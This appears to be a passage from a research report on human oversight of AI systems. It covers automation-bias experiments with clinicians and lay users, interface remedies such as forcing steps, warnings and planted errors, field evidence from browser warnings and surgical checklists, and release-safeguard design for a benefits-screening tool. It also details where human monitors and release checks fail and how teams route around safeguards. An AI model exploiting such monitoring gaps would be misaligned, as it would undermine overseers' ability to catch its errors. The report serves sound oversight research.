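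When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is more reassuring for public opinion than for approvals, because a director who signs on the day of the presentation may have no occasion to reconsider.

### How close these judges are to real approvers

None of these experiments observed a board, a buyer or a release committee deciding whether to approve an AI system. Experiments on such people appear to be very scarce, as do experiments on people who read safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) and *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) examine what practitioners think of such documents and how they come to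 trust them. Whether readers would notice a false claim is a separate question, which researchers could test most directly by planting false claims in a safety case.

A small study in *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) tested professionals on a task that resembles a release decision. Fifteen people with at least two years' experience of A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on real users, predicted the results of 50 such tests. They were right 48.5% of the time, no better than chance, and 49.3% of the time when they were highly confident. A majority vote of all 15 got 24 of the 50 right. Voting had helped Carro and colleagues' volunteers, but it can't help people who share the same errors. These professionals were predicting users' behaviour, though, and had no supplier's claim or evidence to examine.

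Experiments in which volunteers judge short texts could underestimate or overestimate how well approvers judge claims. An approver has weeks to decide, while most volunteers had minutes. The approver can also demand documents or hire an expert, and may know the supplier's record. But volunteers have no colleagues waiting for a launch and haven't already spent money on the product. They also know that the researchers have an answer key, so they have reason to expect that some of the claims are false.

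The director also faces a different decision from the volunteers in the oversight experiments. Most of them had to choose between two answers, so those who couldn't tell which was right had to guess. The director doesn't have to decide whether the filter blocks 99% of harmful requests. Unless her superiors have already announced the launch date, she can withhold her signature until the supplier provides evidence that she or someone she trusts can check.

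## Trials of interface changes and training

A caseworker with forty files waiting can't delay every decision until better evidence arrives. Designers have tried to help such users by changing what the screen shows and when, and employers have tried training them beforehand. A remedy is useful if it prevents more harm from wrong outputs than it causes by making people reject correct ones, and if it takes no more time than the office can spare. The trials tested people who receive or review AI output, so any conclusions about developers and approvers are inferences.

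### Thinking before seeing the answer

Cognitive forcing came to AI from medicine, where it includes checklists, pauses before a diagnosis and requests to rule out an alternative. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos adapted it to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They argued that people rarely study each recommendation and instead decide whether to follow it based on a general impression of how good the system is. An explanation can improve that impression even if nobody reads it closely. A forcing step is supposed to interrupt this habit so that people have some thoughts of their own to compare with the advice.

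In the experiment, 199 online workers looked at pictures of meals and chose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, then a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove in 75% of meals. Some participants worked without AI, and others saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. The forcing designs made people answer before they saw the suggestion, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

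| Choosing the ingredient to remove | No AI | Advice shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong about a meal, forcing more than tripled the share of right answers, but people still did much worse than those who had no AI.

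Forcing also left overall accuracy almost unchanged, which suggests that it lowered accuracy when the AI was right. If the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, the averages imply a drop from about 72% to 67% on the rest. This estimate is rough, because the published averages are statistically adjusted and the overall figures hardly differ. But if a similar drop occurred in an office where the AI was wrong only 1% of the time, forcing would do more harm than good unless the errors it prevented were much more serious than the ones it caused.

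The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly from each other, but they take different amounts of time. A 30-second wait would add half an hour to the day of a caseworker who handles 60 flags, while a button would add only a click per flag. Staff preference is a poor guide for choosing between designs, because people in the experiment who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong.

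Some people also gained more than others. Buçinca and colleagues asked participants how much they enjoyed mental effort. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of answers with both ingredients right from 2% to 11% among those who enjoyed mental effort more. Among the others, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance.

### Heart sounds and a failing AI

The meal experiment tested lay people with an AI whose accuracy stayed the same. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) studied 48 people with medical training as they used an AI that got steadily worse. The participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 resident physicians and 11 experienced physicians. All were told that the AI had been 96% accurate when its developers tested it.

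Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's label before they heard the recording. The other half listened, gave an answer and rated their confidence, then saw the label and could change their answer. The recordings came in four blocks of ten, and the AI was right on 90% of the first block, 60% of the second, 50% of the third and none of the fourth. In the fourth block, the on-screen picture of the heart sound also came from a different recording, as an extra sign that something had gone wrong.

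Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block, they did worse than the AI alone, which would have scored 90%. In the later blocks they did better than the AI, which means they rejected some of its mistakes, but they did worse than the unaided first answers of the group that judged first. Those first answers were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning. Participants could still classify the sounds, but they gave up correct answers after seeing the AI's label.

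Judging before seeing the AI's label didn't improve accuracy overall. In the last block, where every label was wrong, the group that judged first scored 52% and the group that saw the label first scored 65%. There were only two possible answers, so every mistake was an agreement with the AI. The final answers of people who had already formed their own view therefore agreed with the AI 48% of the time.

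The result is evidence that judging first gave no large protection when the AI failed completely, but it is too weak to show that judging first makes people more gullible. The groups' accuracy changed differently over the four blocks, but each group had only 24 people and their scores varied widely. Given that variation, the 12.5-point gap in the last block has a margin of error of about 14 points.

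Few participants realised that the AI was failing. After the experiment, only six of the 48 (12.5%) mentioned its declining reliability without being asked. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed.

Schlicker and colleagues suggest that participants lost confidence in themselves faster than they lost trust in the AI. In the group that judged first, people's confidence in their first answers had clearly fallen by the third block, even though those answers were no less accurate. Their trust in the AI had not clearly fallen until the fourth. Someone who believes a system is 96% accurate and keeps disagreeing with it may reasonably wonder whether she is the one making mistakes. Writing down her own answer first would then do little to help her, because she would blame herself for the growing list of disagreements.

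The evidence for this idea is thin, and the researchers call it exploratory. The decline in confidence became statistically clear one block before the decline in trust, but this doesn't establish that confidence fell faster. Participants rated their confidence after every recording but their trust only after every fifth, so an early fall in trust would have been harder to detect. Across both groups and the whole experiment, confidence after seeing the AI's label fell from 3.39 to 3.04 on a five-point scale, and trust fell by almost the same amount, from 3.40 to 3.03, also on a five-point scale.

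The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness could explain part of the decline, although the steady first answers make that less likely. A real fault might also be subtler than a fall to zero and harder to notice, but a doctor who used the system for months would have more than 40 cases to notice it.

The researchers conclude that doctors shouldn't have to find such faults alone. Hospitals and developers can monitor results across thousands of patients, and an automatic check wouldn't depend on one person's attention.

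The two experiments may have had different results because their comparisons differed. Buçinca and colleagues compared forcing with advice that came with an explanation, and that advice may have been especially persuasive. The heart-sound AI gave only a label. Recording first answers can still be worth the time, because an organisation needs them to measure appropriate reliance. Schlicker and colleagues add that making their own assessments may help doctors keep their skills.

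### Warnings about a particular case

A forcing step requires the same extra thought in every case, including the large majority in which the AI is right. A warning shown only on doubtful cases could direct users' attention to where it is needed. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in a preprint, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. The same team's earlier trial found that flawed advice lowered the scores of physicians trained to use AI.

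In the new trial, 72 physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations. This time, both groups received the errors, but only one group received warnings. As before, the assessors didn't know who was in which group.

The warnings showed physicians ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical test questions above the recommendation, and a percentage and a traffic light for the current case beside it. According to the trial's registry entry, from Lahore University of Management Sciences, three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation. The light was red if their average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%.

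Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher, but the true effect could be anywhere from slight to large (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three cases with errors, it averaged about 15 points on those cases. Both groups worked in sessions of about 75 minutes, so the benefit didn't depend on a longer session.

The trial can't show which part of the warning helped, because every physician in the warned group saw both. The accuracy figure may have made them more careful throughout, or the traffic light may have helped them choose which cases to examine. Separating these effects would require a trial with four groups: one with both parts, one with each part alone and one with neither. Knowing which part helped matters for cost, because the accuracy figure is a line of text, whereas the traffic light needs three more models to assess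 every recommendation.

A larger worry is that the warning light can be wrong. It depends on three other language models to notice a problem, and models trained on similar material may share the same misconception. One of the three, GPT-5.1, belongs to the same family as the model that gave the advice. People inserted the errors used in the trial, and a model may recognise those more easily than errors it would make itself. When all three models confidently agree with a wrong recommendation, the light is green, which gives the physician a new reason not to check the recommendation.

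Physicians who see many false alarms may start to ignore the light, and those who obey every one will discard good advice. Suppose a system is wrong in 20 of 1,000 cases, and the light turns red for 15 of those and for 49 of the 980 correct ones. Only 15 of the 64 red lights, or 23%, then mark a real error. If half the recommendations were wrong, as in the trial, about 94% of red lights would mark a real error. The trial may therefore have given physicians more reason to heed the light than they would have at work.

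Before relying on such a light, a hospital would need to know how physicians respond when the light is wrong. A trial could test this by showing a green light with some wrong recommendations and a red light with some correct ones, and reporting the results for each separately.

### Explanations that are easier to check than the answer

An explanation could make errors easier to find by showing the user the basis for the advice. This worked in the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues when following the explanation was much easier than solving the maze. Such an explanation reduces the effort of checking, since anyone can see whether a line drawn through a maze crosses a wall.

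The benefits tool's one-line reason, "unusually high rent", fails that test. The caseworker can confirm that the rent is high, but she still has to open the file to find out whether that is suspicious. A link to the page of the tenancy agreement that describes the flat would save her the search, and she might then check more files in the same time.

Most explanations of AI output are more like the one-line reason than the line through the maze. *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) tested a common type that shows how much each feature of a case pushed the system towards its answer. In the online experiment, 200 people judged whether each of twelve used cars was worth more or less than $15,000. They gave an answer, saw the AI's and could then change their own. About half of the participants also saw an explanation. The researchers had altered some of the car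 data so that the AI was right only half the time.

Across twelve cars, participants gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one 0.995 times on average and corrected a wrong answer 0.6 times. People who found the AI more transparent were more likely to make both kinds of change.

The researchers then analysed why people who found the AI transparent gave up right answers. The figures below are coefficients from their statistical model. A positive number means greater transparency was associated with giving up more right answers.

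| Route from transparency to giving up right answers | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Directly | −0.255 |
| Through greater trust in the AI's competence | +0.211 |
| Through holding the AI more responsible for the result | +0.217 |
| Total | +0.173 |

On this account, understanding the AI's reasoning helps people resist its mistakes, but it also makes the AI seem more competent and makes them feel less responsible for the result, and these side effects outweigh the benefit. Feeling less responsible could matter in a benefits office, where a caseworker may see a well-explained flag as the tool's decision rather than hers.

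But the experiment gives only weak support for the claim that explanations cause these side effects. The researchers randomly assigned who saw an explanation, but not who found the AI transparent, trusted it or held it responsible. Like the Greek teachers, participants gave their ratings after the task and may have been justifying what they had done. In the randomized comparison between people with and without explanations, the correlation between seeing one and giving up right answers was only 0.105, which in a group of 200 could easily be due to chance.

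Matschak and colleagues propose several safeguards but didn't test them. These include reminding users that the final decision is theirs and asking them to justify any switch to the AI's answer. Accepting the AI's answer takes more effort when users have to justify it, so this request may prevent good switches as well as bad ones.

### Courses and general warnings

Training appeals to organisations because it doesn't require them to redesign any software. A course might teach staff what kinds of mistakes an AI system makes and how to check for them. It helps only if it changes what they do weeks later, when they have a queue of work and the system's answer looks plausible.

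The second physician trial, like the first, had no untrained group, so it can't show whether a course does that. Its participants had to have at least 10 hours of training, including practice in evaluating a model's output. These trained physicians did better with warnings on the screen, which suggests that a course leaves room for improvement. Buçinca and colleagues also cite medical studies in which measures at the moment of decision improved diagnosis more than teaching doctors about bias beforehand. To test a course fairly, researchers would assign staff to it at random, wait a few months and compare how many wrong outputs each group accepted and how many correct ones it rejected.

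A short warning is a much simpler form of training. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in which people sorted images of invented tissue samples. A sample was positive or negative depending on whether it had more dark or more light cells, which most people could judge easily. A simulated AI labelled 60 samples and mislabelled all 10 of one type. Participants then sorted another 25 samples without the AI.

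The first experiment had three groups, with 175 students in total. One group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and the third read nothing about its accuracy. In the other two experiments, some people read a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes. The third experiment also had a group that worked without AI throughout.

| Message | Errors on the samples the AI got wrong, while the AI was on |
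|---|---|
| Experiment 1: none | 29% |
| Experiment 1: "80% are correct" | 20% |
| Experiment 1: "20% are wrong" | 13% |
| Experiment 2: none | about 30% |
| Experiment 2: general warning | about 17% |
| Experiment 3: none | 35% |
| Experiment 3: general warning | 32% |
| Experiment 3: no AI | 4% |

In the first two experiments, the warning seemed very effective for a message that takes seconds to read. In the first, it didn't appear to make people worse on samples the AI labelled correctly. But when the third experiment repeated the second with the same message, the difference between warned and unwarned people almost disappeared. Both groups made at least eight times as many errors on samples the AI labelled incorrectly as people without AI did.

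Vicente and Matute argue that telling people how often the AI is wrong works better than telling them how often it is right. The group averages are consistent with this, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. They also conclude that warnings keep people from repeating the AI's mistakes after it has been switched off. In the third experiment, once the AI was off, warned people made errors on 15% of the kind of samples it had got wrong, unwarned people on 24%, and people who had never had the AI on 6%. The unwarned group differed clearly from the people who had never had the AI, but the warned group didn't differ clearly from either of the other two.

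A general warning may achieve so little because it tells people what they already know. More than 80% of the people with AI in the third experiment said they had noticed errors. They put the error rate at about 20%, close to the true figure of 16.7%, whether or not they had read the warning. They needed to recognise the particular samples on which the AI was wrong, and a general message couldn't help with that. People could also sort this kind of sample correctly by themselves, so a warning might achieve even less where checking takes expertise.

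### Practice with planted errors

A caseworker who is told that the tool makes mistakes may still go months without finding one. Airports have a similar problem, because a screener can watch thousands of X-ray images without seeing a weapon. They use software to insert a picture of a gun or a bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. The screener has to respond as if the object were real, and the machine then reveals that it was planted, whether or not she spotted it.

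Planted images are seeded errors that give the screener practice at recognising threats and feedback on her performance, and give her employer a measure of what she misses. They also make apparent threats more common, and according to signal detection theory, that alone should lower the threshold at which she objects.

We can estimate the effect of that last change for the hypothetical reviewer of AI output with a sensitivity of 2, who misses 90% of errors when 1% of outputs are wrong. Her 1,000 outputs contain 10 real errors. If her manager adds 20 planted errors and she adjusts her threshold to the new rate, she will miss about 77% of all errors. She will then catch two or three of the real errors instead of one, and object to about three correct outputs instead of fewer than one. The gain is modest, and any further improvement would have to come from feedback and practice.

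Checking the planted errors would also take little time. At five minutes each, 20 would take 100 minutes for every 1,000 outputs. But 20 are too few to judge one person by. A caseworker who catches 12 of them has a measured rate of 60%, but her true rate could plausibly be from about 36% to 81%. With 200 planted errors, the range would narrow to about 53% to 67%. An agency would do better to pool the results of a whole team than to discipline one person over one month's poor results.

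The case for planting errors in AI output rests on this reasoning and on the airport analogy. Airports can easily measure how well screeners detect planted images. It is much harder to establish whether the practice makes screeners better at finding real weapons, because real weapons are rare and nobody can count the ones that get through. The analogy is also limited because a screener looks for the shape of an object, whereas a caseworker may have to notice that a reason doesn't follow from the documents. If the planted errors are all crude, such as a wrong date of birth, she may get better at finding wrong dates but not at finding the tool's own mistakes.

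A manager can reduce that risk by planting copies of errors the tool has made, which appeals and audits will reveal. She must also ensure that no planted error affects a claimant. Testing caseworkers with invented claims is safer than putting false flags on real ones, because a caseworker who accepts the error won't stop a real person's rent payments.

To test whether practice with planted errors helps reviewers catch real ones, an agency could give one group planted errors with feedback, a second group planted errors without feedback and a third group no planted errors. After some months, all three groups would check the same mix of correct outputs and the tool's own mistakes.

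### Three months of real oversight

Experiments that last an hour can't show whether people keep paying attention once the work becomes routine. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed an AI learning assistant that 159 statistics students used. Alongside their teaching and marking, the tutors had to read at least five conversations a week, identify bad behaviour by the assistant and write feedback on it.

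The tutors mostly found the work tolerable and felt free to do it in their own way. But they disliked the repetition and the lack of contact with students and fellow tutors, and they couldn't see whether their comments made any difference. For the final weeks, the researchers made six changes to the interface. A filter that let tutors choose which conversations to review made the work more interesting, and a feature for sharing conversations with other tutors gave them a sense of community. Tutors still doubted that their comments mattered.

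That doubt was justified, because the team used the tutors' comments to update the assistant only once. The lecturer wanted to judge the quality of the feedback before letting it affect students. Faas and colleagues conclude that a better interface can't make up for a system that doesn't change in response to overseers' reports. The benefits agency would face the same problem if caseworkers recorded the tool's wrong flags and nobody used those records to correct it.

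The study didn't measure whether more interested tutors catch more errors, and it had only eight participants, no comparison group and a low-stakes task. It is useful because it identifies something the short experiments leave out. In the cost-benefit model, a person who thinks her objection will change nothing expects no benefit from checking, however easy the interface makes it. Feedback on planted errors could show her that someone notices what she catches, but it wouldn't show that her objections improve the system.

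### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Best trial | Effect | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive forcing | Buçinca and colleagues, 199 online workers; Schlicker and colleagues, 48 physicians and students | Following of wrong advice fell from 64% to 48% in the first; no gain in accuracy in the second | People may also reject more correct advice |
| Case-specific warnings | Qazi and colleagues, 72 physicians | Scores 7.6 points higher (1.4 to 13.9) | The warning may miss the errors that AI models share |
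| Explanations | Vasconcelos and colleagues, 731 people in five studies | Less over-reliance on hard mazes | Few real explanations are as easy to check as a path through a maze |
| General AI courses | Two trials of trained physicians, neither with an untrained group | Unknown | Knowing that AI makes mistakes may not help people spot one |
| General warnings | Vicente and Matute, third experiment, 243 people | 32% errors with a warning, 35% without | The difference could be chance, though two earlier experiments found larger ones |
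| Seeded errors | Airport practice rather than a trial | Unknown for AI output | Planted errors may not resemble real ones |
| Redesigned oversight screen | Faas and colleagues, eight tutors | More interesting work and more contact with colleagues | Nobody measured whether tutors caught more errors |

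## Defaults, warnings and checklists tested in the field

Forcing steps, general warnings and courses all require more attention, which busy people have little of. The alternative is to arrange the work so that the safe action takes less effort than the unsafe one. In the cost-benefit model, this means making the check easier to do or harder to skip.

The best field evidence comes from computer security and medicine, where researchers have recorded the decisions people made during their ordinary work. None of these people was overseeing an AI system, so applying the results to AI safeguards is an inference.

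### What made people turn back from a browser warning

When a browser opens a secure connection, the website presents a certificate to prove its identity. If the certificate fails the browser's check, an attacker may be intercepting the connection, or the site's owner may have let the certificate expire. The browser usually can't distinguish these cases, so it shows a full-page warning and lets the user decide whether to continue.

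Akhawe and Felt's *Alice in Warningland* examined 25.4 million security warnings that Chrome and Firefox users saw in 2013. Users clicked through fewer than a quarter of the malware and phishing warnings, although laboratory studies had suggested that most people ignore browser security warnings. Users clicked through 33.0% of Firefox's certificate warnings but 70.2% of Chrome's.

Firefox remembered the exceptions a user had made and Chrome didn't, so Firefox's warning may not have been twice as persuasive. Someone who turned back from one site but visited another nine times despite its warning would have a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox, which would show the second site's warning only once, and 90% in Chrome, which would show it every time. But the warning's design did matter. Felt, Ainslie and colleagues report in *Improving SSL Warnings* that when they showed Chrome users a copy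 of Firefox's warning, the share of warnings that made people turn back rose from about 30% to 44%.

They then redesigned Chrome's own warning, replacing a technical paragraph about certificates with the heading "Your connection is not private" and one plain sentence about attackers stealing information. The old warning gave the safe and unsafe choices equal prominence. The new one made the safe choice a bright blue button and showed the link to continue only after the user clicked on "Advanced". In mid-2014, they randomly assigned users of pre-release versions of Chrome to one of four warnings.

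| Text | Layout | Warnings that made users turn back |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | New, grey background | 58.3% |
| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% |

The plainer text added 1.2 percentage points, which could be due to chance, while the new layout added 26. One likely reason is that few people read the text, since Chrome users made half of these decisions within 2.1 seconds. The new text also wasn't much clearer. In a separate survey that asked people to pick the right threat from two options, 49.2% of those who saw the new text chose correctly, about what guessing would produce, compared with 37.7% for the old text.

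The gain lasted after Google released the grey version to everyone. The share of warnings that made users turn back rose from 37% to 62%, and it was still 61% several months later.

The trial can't separate the effect of the blue button from that of the hidden link, because the new layout included both. Akhawe and Felt had found little evidence that extra clicks deter people. When Firefox users reached the last step for bypassing a certificate warning, they went ahead about 85% of the time. Felt and colleagues cite earlier evidence that such hurdles do help, though by less than the gain they themselves found.

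Users who turn back more often aren't necessarily judging better. The researchers didn't know which warnings marked real attacks, so the new layout may only have made people more willing to leave, whether or not the site was dangerous. That is usually acceptable in a browser, where someone who leaves unnecessarily only misses a web page. A caseworker has no equally safe option, because she can do harm either by stopping a payment or by releasing it. To apply the result to the benefits tool, a designer could make "open the file" the prominent button and put the choice to pay or stop at the end of the file.

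### Safe defaults in programmers' tools

Developers also make security decisions that they may not understand. In *Developers Are Not the Enemy!* (2016), Matthew Green and Matthew Smith argued that experts should stop blaming developers and give them better programming interfaces, the ready-made functions they use to build programs. Most developers aren't security specialists, and one developer's mistake can expose everyone who uses the program. Green and Smith wanted interfaces that are safe by default and hard to misuse. They also asked for a testing mode, because developers sometimes switch off a security check to test a program and forget to switch it back on.

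Acar, Backes and colleagues tested part of this argument in an online experiment, reported in *Comparing the Usability of Cryptographic APIs*. They asked 256 Python developers to complete short encryption tasks with one of five code libraries. Some libraries made the developer choose technical settings such as key length. Others had simpler interfaces with fewer choices.

Simpler libraries seemed to lead to safer code, since developers had fewer settings to choose and so fewer chances to choose an insecure one. But developers using these libraries still struggled to write code that worked and was secure, because some libraries had poor instructions and no examples to copy, and some offered no easy way to store a key safely. For about 20% of the working solutions, the developer believed the code was secure when it wasn't.

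Many more people gave up with some libraries than with others, which weakens the comparison because those who finished with the hardest libraries may have been unusually able or patient. The researchers had also told everyone that the program would protect people in dangerous places, so these developers knew that security mattered. In the password-storage experiments, students who hadn't been asked for security ignored a secure function that was available to them but wasn't the default.

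Acar and colleagues cite a comparison by Finifter, Wagner and Prechelt that supports this distinction. Applications were more secure when the web development framework applied protections automatically, and developers readily forgot or neglected protections they had to apply themselves.

A standard template for screening tools could give the benefits agency's developers a similar advantage. The template would log every decision, send incomplete claims to a person and test results by group unless someone removed those functions. It would still need good examples, since developers who can't make it work will write their own.

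### When warnings multiply

A safe default can't settle every case, so some decisions still need a warning. Each new warning competes for attention with existing ones. Akhawe and Felt found that the most common certificate error made up 56% of Chrome's certificate warnings, and users clicked through 81.8% of those. Expired certificates accounted for 17.6% of the warnings, and users clicked through 57.4% of those. Users also dismissed the common warning faster. This fits the idea that people tire of repeated warnings, but the errors differed in other ways too. For example, an expired certificate may surprise someone because the site worked the day before.

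Hospital prescribing software warns doctors when a patient is allergic to a new drug or already takes one that could interact badly with it. In a 2006 review, van der Sijs and colleagues reported that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts.

Many of those overrides may well have been right, since an alert doesn't always mean the patient is in danger. An override rate doesn't measure how good the decisions were, and neither does the share of AI advice that a person accepts, so a hospital has to review individual cases.

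Sorting alerts by severity may make doctors more likely to accept them. Paterno and colleagues (2009) compared two hospitals that used the same information about drug interactions. One showed every alert the same way. The other blocked the most dangerous combinations, interrupted doctors for moderate ones and showed minor ones without interrupting. Doctors accepted 29% of the moderate alerts at the hospital that sorted them and 10% at the other. The hospitals may have differed in other ways, but the result is consistent with the idea that fewer interruptions make the remaining ones more credible.

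Google recently applied the same principle to sites that don't use encrypted connections. Chrome used to mark them only with a "Not Secure" label. DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026), in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*, explain that users can overlook the label and that it appears after the connection has exposed their data. Chrome now asks users for permission before connecting to these sites.

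Asking every time would have annoyed people, so Google limited the number of prompts. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google waited until encrypted connections were nearly universal and pressed the companies responsible for most of the remaining insecure traffic to fix their sites. Chrome doesn't ask again about a site the user visits regularly, and by default it doesn't ask about private addresses such as home routers, which can't easily get a certificate. In a trial, the median user saw less than one warning a week.

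According to Help Net Security's *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (2026), early data from the full release show that nearly 95% of desktop users see no insecure-site warning in a given week and fewer than 1% see three or more. These figures don't measure how many users turn back when they see a warning.

### The surgical checklist

A checklist also requires attention, but only at fixed moments and to a few named steps. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. The items include confirming the patient's identity and the site of the operation, and counting the instruments.

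Haynes and colleagues (2009) compared results before and after eight hospitals in eight countries introduced a surgical checklist. Ontario later required its hospitals to report publicly on their use of such a checklist, and Urbach and colleagues (2014) made a similar comparison for 101 of those hospitals.

| | Operations | Deaths before | Deaths after | Complications before | Complications after |
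|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight hospitals | about 7,700 | 1.5% | 0.8% | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| Ontario | about 216,000 | 0.71% | 0.65% | 3.86% | 3.82% |

The gains in the eight hospitals were large, but both differences in Ontario could be due to chance.

One explanation is that the first study exaggerated the benefit. It had no comparison group, and staff who knew researchers were watching may have become more careful in general. Deaths fell from roughly 56 to 32, so a modest change in the mix of patients could have affected the result.

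Another possible explanation, argued by the surgeon and patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape in an editorial published with the Ontario results, is that hospitals there completed the form without carrying out the checks. They reported almost universal use, but those reports don't show that anyone counted the instruments. In the eight hospitals, researchers had worked with local teams and measured whether staff carried out six safety steps. The share of patients who received all six rose from 34% to 57%.

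Ontario's hospitals may also have had less to gain, because many already followed the steps and their death rate was lower to begin with. The study could have missed a moderate benefit, since its results are compatible with a fall of up to 20% in the odds of death, though not with the near-halving seen in the eight hospitals.

A trial in Norway suggests that the checklist can help. Haugen and colleagues (2015) introduced it in two hospitals, one surgical specialty at a time and in random order, and complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5% of operations. Most plausibly, the checklist helps when staff carry out the steps, but a requirement to report its use doesn't ensure that they do.

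An agency that requires a checklist before every AI release could easily repeat Ontario's experience. If an item reads "Have you tested results by disability?", a developer can tick it in a second without running a test that may take three weeks. The item should instead require the share of valid claims that the tool wrongly flagged in each group, with a link to the test. Making up a number takes more nerve than carelessly ticking a box, and an auditor can check the number against the test log.

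The list should also be short enough for the team to go through together, with the person who ran each test in the room. Someone present must be able to postpone the release. If the agency introduced the list to its teams in random order, as the Norwegian hospitals did, it could find out whether the list reduced faults in its releases, which it could not learn from completed forms.

### Four design rules for a release

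The field studies support four rules, some better than others. The benefits agency's developers could apply them each time they retrain the tool.

The safe action should be the default, because code is more secure when tools make safe choices for the developer. People also leave unsafe defaults in place. Firefox's last step for bypassing a certificate warning had a ticked box that made the exception permanent, and Akhawe and Felt found that users unticked it only 21.3% of the time. The agency's release system should automatically run the breakdown by age, nationality and disability for every new version, and block the release of any version without results. A developer in a hurry would then have to take an extra step to skip the test. The same reasoning applies to a coding agent's initial permissions and to a system that pauses automatically when nobody answers an alert.

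Interrupt people rarely, and about something specific. This rule rests on the hospital alerts and, more loosely, on the faster dismissal of common browser warnings. Following it takes some arithmetic. Suppose the release system compares 20 groups of claimants, and raises an alarm for any difference that would occur by chance 5% of the time. Even if the tool treated every group equally, the chance of at least one false alarm would be

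1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

A team that released a version every week would get a false alarm in about 33 weeks of the year and would soon learn to ignore it. If the alarm sounded only for differences that occur by chance 0.1% of the time, false alarms would fall to about one release a year, or 2% of releases. These numbers are approximate because the groups overlap. With the stricter limit, the team would also miss more real differences unless it tested more claims. When an alarm does sound, it should name the group and give the number of people affected.

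Designers should make actions reversible where possible, although none of these studies tested this rule and it rests mainly on the cost-benefit model. A mistake that someone can quickly undo does less harm, so it justifies fewer checks beforehand. The new version could first score claims without showing the scores to caseworkers, then run in one office, with the old version ready to take over within minutes. Some harm can't be undone. Google asks users before making an insecure connection because a label can't recall data already sent, and switching back to the old version won't help a tenant whose landlord has evicted her over a stopped payment. To prevent such an eviction, the agency could keep paying rent until a caseworker has reviewed the flag.

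Making an exception should take more effort than following the rule. The main evidence for this is Chrome's redesigned warning, although its hidden link was only part of the change. A team that runs the full set of tests should need no extra paperwork. A team that wants to release without the disability breakdown should have to write down why, get consent from a named person outside the team, and accept an expiry date for the exception. The designer has to be clear about which action is safe, because requiring extra effort to overrule a flag would make agreeing with the tool the default.

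### Workarounds and defaults that don't fit

If a safeguard takes extra effort, people may avoid the safeguard instead of the danger. Felt and colleagues mention participants in an earlier study who asked to switch browsers because they found Firefox's warning too complicated to get past. Similarly, a development team might get around a safeguard by calling every release an emergency, or by splitting a large change into small ones that each fall below the threshold for testing.

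The agency should therefore count exceptions and read the reasons for them. If a third of releases use the emergency route, the team may be evading the tests, or the tests may not suit the work, and the agency can't tell which from the count alone.

Defaults can also be wrong for some people, and they do more harm when they are hard to change. Strom and colleagues (2010) tested a near-complete block on prescribing warfarin, a drug that prevents clots, together with an antibiotic that can make it cause dangerous bleeding. The block did well on the usual measure, compliance. Clinicians dropped the order after 57% of the alerts, compared with 14% in the comparison group. But four patients had delays in treatment they needed, and the researchers ended the trial early.

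An AI release system could cause the same kind of harm. Suppose a fault makes the tool flag every claim from one housing association, and the developers have a correction ready on Friday afternoon. If the system requires a breakdown of results by disability that takes until Tuesday, the faulty version will keep running all weekend. The agency could let the developers return to an earlier, tested version without running the full set of tests. It could also let them switch off the screening while they test a new version. Claims would then go to caseworkers without a score, which is slower, but the developers wouldn't have to choose between releasing an untested correction and leaving a known fault in place.

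## Records, surveys and interviews from workplaces that use AI

Some people switch off a safeguard that keeps interrupting them, and Anthropic has counted how often this happens with its AI agent, Claude Code. The agent writes software by editing files and running commands on the user's computer. In its manual setting, it asks for consent before doing either, so a developer may have to answer dozens or hundreds of permission prompts a day.

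Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's company report *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026, updated October). Most commands are harmless, so this figure doesn't prove carelessness. If 1 in 1,000 were dangerous, a user who refused only the dangerous ones would approve 99.9%.

Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. They may reject a plan because they want a different design, so this figure doesn't measure how well they spot danger. But they evidently still judge the agent's work when they have a reason to, and they have more reason to with plans, since rejecting a bad plan gets them a better program while refusing a command mostly delays them.

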